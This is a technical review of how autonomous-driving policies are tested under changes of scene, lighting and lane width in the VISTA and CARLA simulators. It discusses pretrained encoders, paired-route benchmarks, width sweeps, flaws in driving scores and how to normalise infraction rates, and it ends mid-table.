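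Holm correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive in the whole set of comparisons at or below 5%. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. Suppose three comparisons give p-values of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040. The first is below 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 and counts as a real difference. The second is above 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, so the tester stops there, and neither the second nor the third counts as a real difference, although both are below 0.05.

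Mallak and Maalouf report no p-values with their success rates for these tests. They also don't mention training several copies of each policy, so small differences between policies may be due to the training seed.

### Which single changes did most harm

The table compares the average drop across policies with the drop for one policy that used pretrained features from the BLIP-2 model. This policy succeeded in 100% of its drives in the training setup, so its percentage drops are also percentage-point drops.

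| Change | Average drop | Drop for the BLIP-2 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% | 39.4% |
| Day to night | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% | Not tested alone |

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that scene and time of day matter most. This is true on average, but two factors with the same average effect can affect individual policies very differently. For the BLIP-2 policy, the urban road was five times as harmful as night. In the related study, night did more harm than the urban road to a convolutional policy without pretrained features, which succeeded 55% of the time on the urban road by day but only 30% on the rural road at night.

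The average drop for rain is not really comparable with the others. All the rain recordings are urban, so rain is a single change only for a policy that had also trained on urban roads in dry weather. One policy had, using BLIP-2 features and training in three setups. Its success rate in the rain was 93.1%, or 6.9 points below 100%, so the average drop for rain probably comes from this one unusually robust policy.

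Some drops in the study are far larger. The drop from autumn to spring was 84.6%, but the only autumn policy the researchers describe was trained on a single recording.

The drop at night could also come from the road, if the night recordings follow different streets. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the same camera frames a night-time look. For all the policies, removing a pedestrian from the car's way changed the planned path only 0.23 to 0.47 times as much as the night-time look did. Three policies planned to drive 12% to 37% faster in the dark version and to pass 24 to 47 centimetres closer to the pedestrian. The study measured plans, not closed-loop driving, but it shows that a change of lighting alone can be harmful.

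### Pretrained features

Mallak and Maalouf trained three kinds of network directly on camera images. Over the 15 shifted setups, a simple fully connected network had a success rate of 36.9%. A convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, reached 40.4%, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, reached 57.2%.

They then gave the transformer pretrained features instead of raw pixels. An encoder trained on a very large collection of general images turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the driving policy learns to steer from these lists. The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights don't change while the policy trains. The researchers used three encoders: DINO, which learned from images alone, and CLIP and BLIP-2, which learned from images with text.

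| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All 15 setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
| Transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| Transformer with DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Transformer with CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% |

The benefit of pretrained features appears with all three encoders and is too large to be chance variation in one training run. The advantage of the plain transformer over the convolutional network is less certain. In the related study, Mallak and colleagues also tested transformers without pretrained features, which did about as well as the convolutional network.

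Pretrained features also take time to compute. The plain transformer took about 17 milliseconds per image, DINO about 2.4 times as long, and BLIP-2 about 2.4 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 47 metres in 2.4 seconds, so a policy this slow could not drive at that speed on a real road. Mallak and colleagues cut the time by a factor of 2.4 by computing features for a random half of the patches. This raised average success outside the training conditions from 84% to 90%, perhaps because the policy could no longer rely on any particular patch.

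The robustness seems to come partly from freezing the encoder. An encoder adjusted during training may come to depend on details that happen to predict steering in the training recordings. *FROST-Drive* (Dong and Zhu, 2026) reports that a frozen encoder generalised better than one fine-tuned on driving data. *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking* (2025) found that freezing the encoder raised parking success under changed visual conditions by about 14% compared with leaving it adjustable.

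*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pretrained features help with appearance itself. The team used an image generator to redraw 2,304 real road scenes in ten styles, such as heavy snow and sunset. The layout stayed almost unchanged, so the correct path was the same in every style. Existing planners often did much worse in the new styles, while versions of three planners with frozen features stayed stable in styles they had not trained on.

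None of these studies changed only the colour of the lane lines. A policy that uses a frozen encoder still learns from the training roads which of the encoder's features to use. If every line in training was white, the policy could learn to respond only to white lines, even if the encoder represents both white and yellow paint well.

### When two changes interact

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The following invented numbers show lane departures in 100 drives by one agent trained on white lines and wide lanes.

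| Line colour (invented data) | 3.75 m lane | 3.0 m lane |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2 | 6 |
| Yellow | 5 | 15 |

Yellow paint adds 3 departures on the wide lane and 9 on the narrow one. If the effects simply added up, the last setup would have 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 departures. The interaction is the difference between the actual and the expected number:

interaction = 15 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 6

However, yellow paint multiplies the departures by 2.5 on both lanes, so there is no interaction when its effect is measured as a ratio. The tester should therefore decide before the test whether to compare differences or ratios.

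In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested robot arms in simulation, changing seven factors, such as lighting and camera position, one at a time and in pairs. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder factor alone. If the invented agent followed this pattern, it would instead have about 6 departures on the narrow yellow lane.

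The departure count can also show an interaction even when the policy reacts to yellow paint in the same way on wide and narrow lanes. Suppose yellow lines make a 2-metre-wide car drive 30 centimetres too far to the right in both lanes. This leaves 57.5 centimetres of room on the right in the wide lane but only 20 in the narrow one, so the same wobble causes many more departures in the narrow lane. A record of the car's position would show the same shift in both lanes.

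### Interactions in the VISTA results

For the BLIP-2 policy, the published success rates fill a real table of this kind:

| Scene | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100% | 92.1% |
| Urban | 60.6% | 84.8% |

Adding the two separate drops gives an expected success rate of 52.7% on the urban road at night. The actual rate was 32 points higher, and the policy drove much better on this road at night than by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore edges the policy needs.

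Another explanation is that the daytime urban recordings were made on a harder road. The same policy succeeded 80.7% of the time in the city in the rain, 20 percentage points more than in dry weather, and street lighting can't explain that difference. With animals in place of cars, dry urban days were again the worst of the three urban conditions. In the related study, four of the five policies also did better on urban roads in the rain than in dry weather. Mallak and Maalouf don't report that the recordings in different conditions follow the same streets, so differences between roads may account for most of the apparent interaction between scene and time.

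The hard urban setup also explains why all three policies with pretrained features in the table of architectures did better after three changes than after two. One setup with one change and one with two use dry urban days, but none with three changes does. Without dry urban days, the BLIP-2 policy's averages fall steadily, from about 96% after one change to 92% after two and 90% after three.

Mallak and Maalouf describe changes of season and time of day as especially harmful together, citing an 81% drop from a spring day to a summer night. To show that the two changes interact, they would need to know how the same policy drives on a spring night, and there is no such recording. Comparing the 81% drop with the 31% average for night also mixes a weak policy with stronger ones. The only spring-trained policy they describe was a plain transformer with five training recordings, while the average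 appears to include policies with pretrained features.

A gap in the setups also affects their advice about training data. They found that after one change, a policy trained on snowy winter days succeeded 98% of the time, against 65% for one trained on dry summer days. But in the main set of 16 setups, only one differs from the winter training setup in a single factor, with animals replacing the cars. The summer policy's average includes the changes to night and to an urban road.

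Comparing drops in success rate instead of the rates themselves can also mislead. A transformer that received 16 successive frames scored 61.0% in its training setup and 60.5% after one change. Mallak and Maalouf count this as resilience to the first change, but the policy already drove badly in the training setup, so its success rate had less room to fall than that of a policy that started at 100%.

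### A change of scene also changes the lane

Urban roads can differ from rural ones in lane width, line colour, kerbs, parked cars and shadows. Some of the 31% drop could come from the lanes themselves, but their effect cannot be separated from the others in this study. Snow also changes more than one condition at once, since it can hide the lane lines and whiten the verges. In the related study, the convolutional policy succeeded in 14% of rural snow drives with other cars, while the two policies with BLIP-2 features reached 96% and 99%. Hidden lane lines or white surroundings may have caused the convolutional policy's failures.

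A change that looks like a single factor can contain more than one. For example, every shifted setup with cars in the related study also used car types absent from training. Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge that their factors are coarse and propose finer, possibly continuous levels, which would suit lane width.

A tester could study line colour in VISTA by recolouring the lines in the recorded frames before the simulator redraws them. The road, the recorded path and the limit for leaving the lane would stay the same. Lane width is harder to change, because moving the lines in the frames would leave the kerbs and the recorded path where they were. With the example rule, the limit would also stay at half the old road width unless the tester reset it. Resetting only the limit would change the number of recorded lane departures without changing the policy's input images.

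## Paired routes and width sweeps in the CARLA simulator

Testing a new condition in VISTA usually required a new recording, so the street could change along with the weather or the light. In CARLA, roads are 3D models, so a tester can send an agent down the same street twice and change only one object. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) used this to build matched pairs of routes. Later that year, *Beyond Infraction Scores* reused their framework for sweeps, in which a passage between obstacles narrows in small, measured steps.

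Neither study changed the colour of the lane lines or the width of the painted lane, but their methods still apply to lane tests. The width sweep also exposed a flaw in the driving score that matters whenever the car should stop.

### One hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive is a benchmark of 200 paired routes, averaging 219 metres in length, all in Town 13, a CARLA map of about 100 square kilometres. One route in each pair uses standard CARLA content of the kind the agents trained on. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic but changes one feature, such as the angle of a car parked partly in the lane. If an agent repeatedly steers around the normally parked car but hits the one at an unusual angle, the angle is probably the cause, because the road and traffic are the same.

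The 17 kinds of change fall into four categories. The table shows the average drop in the harmonic mean of the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) for the four agents that drove well on the standard routes. The harmonic mean is 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR).

| Category | Correct response | Example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Drive on as usual | Construction site beside the road | 4% |
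| Visual, longitudinal | Slow down or stop | Animal crossing instead of a pedestrian | 7% |
| Visual, lateral | Steer around something | Unfamiliar obstacle in the lane | 34% |
| Behaviour | Do something rare in training | Wait at a completely blocked road | 54% |

In the behaviour pairs, unlike the others, the correct response differs between the two routes. A driver should brake for both a pedestrian and a deer, so that pair tests only whether the agent copes with the unfamiliar shape. A completely blocked road, however, is paired with an open road, where the driver should keep going. The large fall in this category therefore shows that the agents cannot handle blocked roads, but not how much the look of the blockage matters. Similarly, changing a lane's width can change the correct response, while changing its colour does not.

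One of the behaviour tests puts a wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it is plain brick. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed agents treating the picture as more road. The combined score of all four agents fell from about 100 to 0. A score of 0 means they also failed at the brick wall, so the photographs cannot fully explain the failures. Comparing brick with photographs on the same street would isolate the effect of the picture.

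### Removing one cue at a time

The tests on construction sites come closest to removing a lane line. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, scored 33 on the standard sites and 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, went from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign. It still received the sign's position, so it had apparently learned to change lanes for cones. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way.

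The 100 pairs of routes are divided among 17 kinds of change, so each kind has only about six pairs. A fall from 100 to 0 is still hard to attribute to chance, but smaller differences between kinds of change may be random.

Infraction counts can be misleading, as a test with partly covered stop signs shows. SimLingo, an agent with one front camera and a vision-language model, committed stop infractions in 6% of cases with normal signs and 33% with partly covered ones. It still recognised the covered signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA recorded as a failure to stop. Yellow lane lines could likewise shift a car's position enough to cause infractions, even if the policy recognises them as lane lines.

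The only change to road paint in the modified simulator is the removal of a STOP marking at one place in Town 13. Testers can use it to check whether an agent depends on the marking or on the sign.

### What the 22.8% average means

Across seven learned agents, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. This is a relative fall:

relative fall = (standard success rate − changed success rate) / standard success rate

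PlanT 2.0's success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.0% on the changed routes, a relative fall of 31.8%. The success rate of Orion, which combines six cameras with a large language model, fell from 52.0% to 46.0%, a relative fall of 11.5%. Ranking the two by relative fall alone would put Orion first, although PlanT 2.0 still completed more of the changed routes. The average success rate of the seven agents fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

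Relative changes are especially unreliable for weak agents. On the routes that required steering around something, the UniAD agent's combined score rose by 84%, but that was only from about 7 to 13, and UniAD still failed most of the time.

Each figure is an average over three evaluation seeds. The researchers used the developers' published networks for most agents, including PlanT 2.0 and Orion, so the results don't cover differences between retrained copies.

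Newer systems do better. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) trained SimLingo further on dangerous situations that its own driving had caused, paired with an expert's corrections. Success rose from 55% to 66% on the changed routes but hardly changed on the standard routes (79.3% to 80.0%). The retrained agent stops on some of the blocked roads where SimLingo often drove into the obstacle. The researchers also replaced the agent's vision-language model, so the extra training may not account for the whole gain.

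Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, left the driving networks unchanged and added a layer of software that can take over steering or speed for particular manoeuvres. With an agent called AutoMoT, average success over both halves of the pairs rose from 64% to 82%, then to 89% after they revised the software using some of the Fail2Drive routes. The 82% is better evidence of how the system handles new situations, because the developers had already worked with some of the routes before the later test. The best combination, with an agent called BridgeDrive, reached 96.5% after the revisions.

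### Why an expert driver is not enough to label a route

Some of the changed routes might be impossible, in which case failing them would not show that an agent lacks skill. To check this, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended an existing driver that reads the exact state of the simulation and follows hand-written rules. This driver, which they call the expert, succeeded on 97.0% of drives on the standard routes and 95.3% on the changed ones, so impossible routes can explain only a small part of the learned agents' failures.

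The expert completing a route proves that the route is drivable, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the expert may lack a rule for the situation. Zhong and colleagues make the same point about their own search for safe manoeuvres, which covers a limited set of candidates and can miss a solution outside it.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* reports a test in which the researchers placed a vending machine 49 to 68 centimetres into the lane, always leaving at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. HiP-AD, a learned agent with six cameras, passed it cleanly in 20 of its 36, so the passage was wide enough at some of these depths. TF++ passed cleanly 8 times, refused 25 times and touched the machine 3 times. If the researchers had used the expert to decide which passages were possible, they would have labelled every one blocked,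 and counted TF++'s 25 refusals as correct and HiP-AD's 20 clean passes as mistakes.

The study therefore labels each passage from its measured width. Software checks the planned layout to within 5 millimetres, then places the objects in the simulator and measures how far they move. Of 23 candidate objects for one test, seven passed every check before placement but then tipped, rolled, sank or fell through the road in the simulator.

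The researchers also deliberately include passages that are too narrow to drive through safely. An earlier CARLA study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), uses only situations in which safe driving is possible, so it attributes every incident to the agent. This makes incidents easy to interpret, but a test without impossible passages cannot show whether an agent stops when it can't pass safely.

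### Narrowing the gap between two parked cars

The main width test uses two parked Dodge Chargers, one on each side of the road. The researchers moved them together in 12 steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to a closed road, and ran each agent three times per step. They labelled a gap passable if it was at least 2.30 metres, which is the width of the agent's car plus 23 centimetres on each side for the mirror and a safety margin. Eight gaps were passable, and the widest of the four blocked ones was 2.07 metres.

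Each run answers two questions: did the agent try to drive through, and did it get through without touching anything? The study calls the probability of an attempt commitment and the probability of a clean pass competence. For a free width x,

commitment(x) = Pr(attempt | x)

competence(x) = Pr(clean pass | x)

With three runs per width, the observed share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the results at all widths together:

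P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

Here β sets how steep the curve is, and x*, the boundary, is the width at which the probability is one half. Some agents switch from always failing to always succeeding between two neighbouring widths, which leaves no slope to fit, so their boundary is the midpoint of those two widths. For example, the expert refused at 3.02 metres and passed at 3.26, so its boundary is 3.14 metres.

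A summary measure, decision accuracy, gives equal weight to passing where the agent should pass and stopping where it should stop:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes on passable widths + share of stops on blocked widths)

TFv6, a learned agent with a camera, lidar and radar, stopped in all 12 runs on blocked widths. On passable widths, it refused 8 of 24 runs and attempted the other 16. Its commitment boundary is 2.82 metres and its competence boundary is 2.84 metres, so when it tried to pass, it nearly always succeeded. If all 16 attempts were clean, its decision accuracy in this test would be ½ × (16/24 + 12/12) = 0.83. Its main error was refusing gaps it could have used. At 2.82 metres, a centred car has 49 centimetres to spare on each side.

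SimLingo, by contrast, tried to drive through at every width, including the closed road. Its competence boundary was 3.38 metres, so it needed about 77 centimetres on each side to have an even chance of passing cleanly between the two parked cars.

Each published decision accuracy is an average over this test and two others, in which the agent turns left across oncoming traffic and the gap between cars varies in time instead of width. TFv6 averages 0.60 and the expert 0.74. TFv6's average is lower than its score between the parked cars partly because, in the left-turn tests, it waited at only 6 of the 29 gaps that were too short.

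A decision accuracy near 0.5 can result from opposite faults, since an agent that always stops scores 0.5 and so does one that never stops but passes every passable gap cleanly. This mattered when the researchers gave a warehouse robot extra training. In one set of aisles, the original robot passed cleanly in 11 of 35 runs on passable gaps and stopped in all 15 runs on blocked ones. After the training, it passed cleanly in all 35 and stopped in none of the 15. Its average decision accuracy over three sets of aisles rose from 0.34 to 0.50, even though it no longer stopped at blocked gaps.

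### How hitting a car can beat stopping

The standard driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions, cannot separate these two kinds of behaviour. The table shows the results for the four blocked widths, with 12 runs per agent.

| Agent | Mean driving score | Runs in which it stopped | Runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 52.2 | 0 | 12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 44.0 | 3 | 6 |
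| TF++ | 40.6 | 12 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 39.2 | 11 | 1 |
| TFv6 | 39.1 | 12 | 0 |
| Expert | 37.8 | 12 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 36.1 | 0 | 12 |

SimLingo has the highest score although it hit a parked car every time. The three agents that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6, which suggests that the blockage stood about 40% of the way along the route, because an agent that stops there without an infraction scores about 40. Under the older scoring rules, CARLA multiplies the score by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle, so an agent that hits one vehicle and finishes the route scores 60. Stopping would score higher only if the blockage stood more than 60% of the way along.

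BridgeDrive is an exception. It also hit something every time, but it scored lower than the agents that stopped. A second collision would explain the low score, because two collisions reduce it to 100 × 0.60² = 36. The study doesn't give the number of collisions per run, but it reports that BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres.

CARLA's newer scoring formula does not solve the problem. With the current coefficient of 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, one collision leaves a score of 100 / 1.7 = 58.8 and two collisions leave 100 / 2.4 = 41.7. Driving through with two collisions would now score slightly higher than stopping at 40% of the route. CARLA introduced this formula to fix the opposite problem, which was that the score rewarded stopping early. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) had already proposed a revised score that greatly reduced the reward for stopping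 after one kilometre.

Fail2Drive handles blocked roads better by removing the obstacle after 60 seconds. An agent that waits can then finish the route and get a full score.

The driving score also does not reflect close calls. In another width test, TF++, TFv6 and BridgeDrive made 42 clean passes between barriers, and in 15 of them the car came within 13 centimetres of a barrier. Those 15 drives scored between 86 and 97.

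### One seed, two results

Five runs in this study, all with the same scenario and evaluation seed, produced the two driving scores mentioned earlier, 53.7 and 32.2. Two of the runs started with the same command. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which CARLA's physics engine calculated the motion differently. Multiplying 53.7 by the 0.60 penalty for a vehicle collision gives 32.2, so the lower score probably reflects one extra recorded collision.

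*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports a compatible result from tests with cars and pedestrians. CARLA's variation stayed within acceptable limits only when the computer ran at 75% capacity or less and the simulation ended at the first vehicle collision. Lane crossings involve no impact, so lane-keeping drives may be more repeatable than drives into parked cars.

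They may not be identical, however. Small differences in a graphics processor's calculations can shift a planned path by a few centimetres, and that difference can grow in a closed-loop test. *VLG-Drive* (2026) found that a single drive's score in HUGSIM, another driving simulator, had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs on the same type of processor. The same noise changes the mean score over 420 scenarios by less than one point. Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA may give inconsistent results, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

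*Beyond Infraction Scores* handles this variation by treating every run as one random draw and combining all runs at the same width, whatever their seed. It estimates the uncertainty of a boundary with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets of runs from those at each width, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the resulting boundaries gives a 95% interval. For TFv6's commitment boundary of 2.82 metres, the interval is 2.59 to 3.06 metres, so an agent with a boundary of 2.90 metres would not be clearly different.

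With only three runs per width, these intervals may still be too narrow. If an agent passes all three, every bootstrap resample at that width contains only successes, so the interval doesn't account for the chance that the agent could fail there. More runs near the boundary would help, but testing all seven agents already takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

### The constants behind the labels

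One objection to decision accuracy is that the researchers chose the width at which a passage counts as blocked. The blocked gap of 2.07 metres is 23 centimetres wider than the car, and one version of PlanT 2.0 drove through it without contact in all three runs. The researchers leave such runs out of decision accuracy. The 2.30 metre limit is therefore a judgement about how much room a careful driver should want, not a physical limit.

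The researchers checked how much this choice matters by counting the 2.07 metre gap as passable. This turns three of TFv6's correct stops into wrong refusals and lowers its best possible decision accuracy between the parked cars from 0.83 to ½ × (16/27 + 9/9) = 0.80. They separately varied the safety margin for turning across traffic, usually 0.5 seconds, between 0 and 1 second.

Across these checks, the expert stayed first, with an average decision accuracy of 0.70 to 0.83, and TFv6 stayed second, with 0.58 to 0.64. SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed last, with 0.22 to 0.33. The order of the agents in between changed, so it depends on the constants.

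This check only made the width rule more lenient. A stricter tester might require 40 centimetres of clearance on each side, which would set the limit at 2.64 metres. Some of TFv6's refusals could then count as correct stops, and clean passes through the same gaps would count as errors. The commitment and competence curves don't depend on the limit, so a reader who disagrees with 2.30 metres can still use them.

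### Why a gap between obstacles is not a narrow lane

TFv6's boundary of 2.82 metres isn't comparable with the 2.50 to 2.75 metres at which the BMW in Valencia became unreliable, because the BMW drove in painted lanes and handed control to a human. A boundary measured with one kind of obstacle doesn't even hold for another.

In a second width test, the researchers replaced the parked cars with a vending machine on one side and two street barriers on the other. Every agent tried to pass at every width from 3.06 down to 2.32 metres, including TFv6, which had not attempted many of the wider gaps between parked cars. SimLingo passed cleanly down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any agent, although it had needed the widest gap between the parked cars. HiP-AD did better than the other sensor-based agents between the cars (2.51 metres) but worst between the barriers (2.85 metres). Performance evidently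 depends on the type of obstacle as well as the width of the gap.

Even with about 8 metres free, TFv6 refused to pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but it passed 12 other objects every time. Four refusals are too few to be sure that the objects caused them. If the objects did, a test that uses them would partly measure how the agent reacts to vending machines and chairs.

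A narrow painted lane can continue for kilometres, much longer than any of these gaps. The passage between two parked cars, for example, is only a few metres long. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of drifting too far in any 5 metre stretch, independently of the others. It gets through a 5 metre gap 99% of the time, but it stays inside an equally narrow lane for 200 metres only about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰).

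Parked cars also stand well above the road, so lidar and radar can detect them, whereas a painted line is flat. An agent that judges the room between parked cars well could be relying on lidar and have little ability to judge width from lane lines.

It is also less clear when an agent should stop in a narrow lane than at a closed gap. Stopping is correct at a closed gap because the car cannot get through without a collision. If a painted lane is narrower than the car but the road beyond the lines is clear, the car can continue by crossing a line, so waiting forever would be strange. A tester who wanted to use decision accuracy for lane width would first have to decide which painted lanes, if any, should make an agent stop.

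Finally, the two tests measure the car differently. Between obstacles, any part of the body can cause a collision. CARLA's lane detector uses the space between the wheels, so a mirror or bulging side can extend over a line without triggering it. A car with the same wobble can therefore pass in a painted lane and fail in an equally wide gap between walls.

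## Comparing infraction counts between agents and setups

In the tests with parked cars, every agent made the same number of runs through the same short gap, so readers can compare the counts directly. Most lane-keeping tests are less uniform. Agents cover different distances at different speeds, some drives end early, and a narrower lane leads to more line crossings even if the steering stays the same. Two counts can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to how well the agents cope with a new colour or width.

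### Distance driven

Suppose agent A crosses a lane line 12 times in 40 km and agent B does so 6 times in 8 km. A's rate is 0.30 crossings per kilometre and B's is 0.75, so B has the higher rate despite its lower count.

The difference in rates could still be luck. If both agents had the same true rate and crossings happened independently, each of the 18 crossings would have a probability of 8/48, or 1/6, of being one of B's. The chance of B having at least 6 of them is

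p = Σ C(18, k) × (1/6)ᵏ × (5/6)¹⁸⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.065, summed from k = 6 to k = 18

This one-sided test is appropriate only if the tester suspected that B was worse before seeing the counts. Otherwise the p-value should be about twice as large. The 95% interval for the ratio of B's infraction rate to A's runs from 0.77 to 7.2, so B's rate could be 23% lower than A's or about seven times as high. If both agents drove twice as far with the same infraction rates, the one-sided p-value would fall to about 0.011.

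An agent's infraction rate per kilometre also depends on how difficult the route is. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, by Klingner, Müller and colleagues, compares CARLA routes of different lengths. Lane following made up about 45% of the driving on the shortest routes, which have one junction or turn each, and about 78% on routes longer than a kilometre. Suppose an agent crosses lines 0.2 times per kilometre while following a lane and twice per kilometre elsewhere. If those percentages are shares of distance, its overall rate is about 1.2 per kilometre on the shortest routes and 0.6 on the long ones. Rates from different sets of routes are comparable only if the tester calculates them separately for each type of road.

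The infraction rate also depends on whether it is averaged across drives or calculated from pooled totals. Suppose one drive crosses a line and ends after 10 metres, a rate of 100 per kilometre, and another has one crossing in a full kilometre, a rate of 1. The average of the two rates is 50.5, but the pooled rate is about 2, from two crossings in 1.01 km. *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) pooled counts and distances before dividing, to avoid this distortion. Their earlier *Driving Beyond Privilege* describes calculating each measure per drive and then averaging, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable. A weakness of pooling is that the longest drives dominate the result.

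### Agents that stop or hardly move

*Dreaming Across Towns* trained variants of one camera-based agent in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others, without traffic. One variant learned to hide which training town an image came from, but lacked a second training signal that would have helped it keep useful information about the scene. In Town03, one of the test towns, it drove at less than 1 km/h. The table compares it with the most successful variant. Each figure is an average over five training seeds, with 60 drives per seed. The totals and hourly rates are approximate, calculated from the published averages.

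| Measure | Most successful agent | Nearly stationary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful drives | 36.6% | 0% |
| Mean speed | 16.0 km/h | 0.9 km/h |
| Distance in 60 drives | 5.17 km | 1.34 km |
| Collisions per km | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lane crossings in 60 drives | 514 | 300 |
| Lane crossings per km | 99.5 | 224 |
| Lane crossings per hour | 1,590 | 204 |

The nearly stationary agent has fewer crossings in total, more than twice as many per kilometre, and about one eighth as many per hour. It also has no collisions. Distance is usually the better divisor for a lane-keeping test, because the car has to cover the route and driving slowly lowers the rate per hour. However, the rate per kilometre becomes unstable when an agent barely moves, since one crossing in 5 metres is 200 per kilometre. Reports should therefore give the success rate and the distance driven alongside any infraction rate.

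Rules for ending a drive have a similar effect. In this study, a drive ended after a collision, one second off the road, three seconds in the wrong lane or ten seconds below 1 km/h. Dividing infractions by distance corrects for early endings only if the risk is the same all along the route, which it seldom is. Suppose each route has a sharp bend after 400 metres. An agent that drives well until it leaves the road in the bend has 2.5 infractions per kilometre, while one that always stops after 390 metres has none. Comparing only the stretches that both agents drove would be fair but would leave out the bend.

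*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* worked out how far an agent should drive to get the highest score under CARLA's older formula. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction completed, and I the average factor by which infractions multiply the score per kilometre. The expected score is roughly

score(x) = 100 × x × I^(xL)

and it is highest at

x = −1 / (L × ln I)

For the agent TransFuser++, the researchers estimated L at 10.3 km and I at 0.43. The best place to stop was therefore 11.5% of the way along the route, after about 1.2 km. In practice, they set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km. The average score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 although the agent drove no better, and route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%.

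CARLA's current formula removes this incentive. If infractions add k per kilometre to the penalty sum, the expected score becomes 100x / (1 + kLx), which increases with x for any value of k. Continuing can still raise the score very little. With kL = 10, an agent scores 8.3 for completing half the route and 9.1 for completing all of it.

Slower driving can also turn one kind of infraction into another. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) added a software guard to TFv6, the agent that did not drive through many of the wider gaps between parked cars. The guard checks each command against five safety rules just before it reaches the car. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The table gives the share of the changed Fail2Drive routes on which each infraction occurred.

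| Infraction | TFv6 | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Hitting a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hitting a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The three collision figures add up to 26.0 per 100 routes without the guard and 14.0 with it. With slow driving included, the total is 98.3 without the guard and 106.0 with it. A single infraction count would make the guard look slightly harmful, even though it nearly halved the collisions.

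With the guard, the success rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, but the driving score rose only from 79.5 to 80.0. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues explain that the driving score penalises both collisions and stalled routes, so replacing one with the other hardly changes it. Slow driving evidently doesn't lower the success rate, because 92% of the guarded drives were too slow and 81% still succeeded. The scores without the guard come from a public leaderboard and those with it from the researchers' own runs, so a difference of half a point means little.

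Similarly, in a colour test, a policy that slows down at yellow lines might cross fewer of them, and the problem would show only in its speed and completion time.

### How many more crossings to expect in a narrow lane

The expected number of infractions per kilometre changes with lane width, even if the car's steering doesn't. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide might sway about the lane centre with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. Its margin on each side is 0.85 metres (3.4 standard deviations) in a 3.5 metre lane, but only 0.475 metres (1.9 standard deviations) in a 2.75 metre lane. If the car's position follows a normal distribution, the share of time it spends over either line rises from 0.07% in the wider lane to 5.7% in the narrower one.

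The number of crossings follows from Rice's formula, a standard result about randomly varying signals. For a car that is centred on average, the number of outward crossings per second, counting both sides, is

crossings per second = (1/π) × (σᵥ/σ) × exp(−m² / 2σ²)

Here m is the side margin, σ is the standard deviation of the car's sideways position, and σᵥ is the standard deviation of its sideways speed. If the steering stays the same, σ and σᵥ do too, so only the exponential changes. The ratio between the two lanes is

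exp((3.4² − 1.9²) / 2) ≈ 53

The table assumes a σᵥ of 15 centimetres per second to convert this ratio into numbers of crossings. Its last row shows what happens if the car also drives 10 centimetres to the right of the centre on average.

| Quantity | 3.5 m lane | 2.75 m lane |
|---|---|---|
| Side margin | 0.85 m | 0.475 m |
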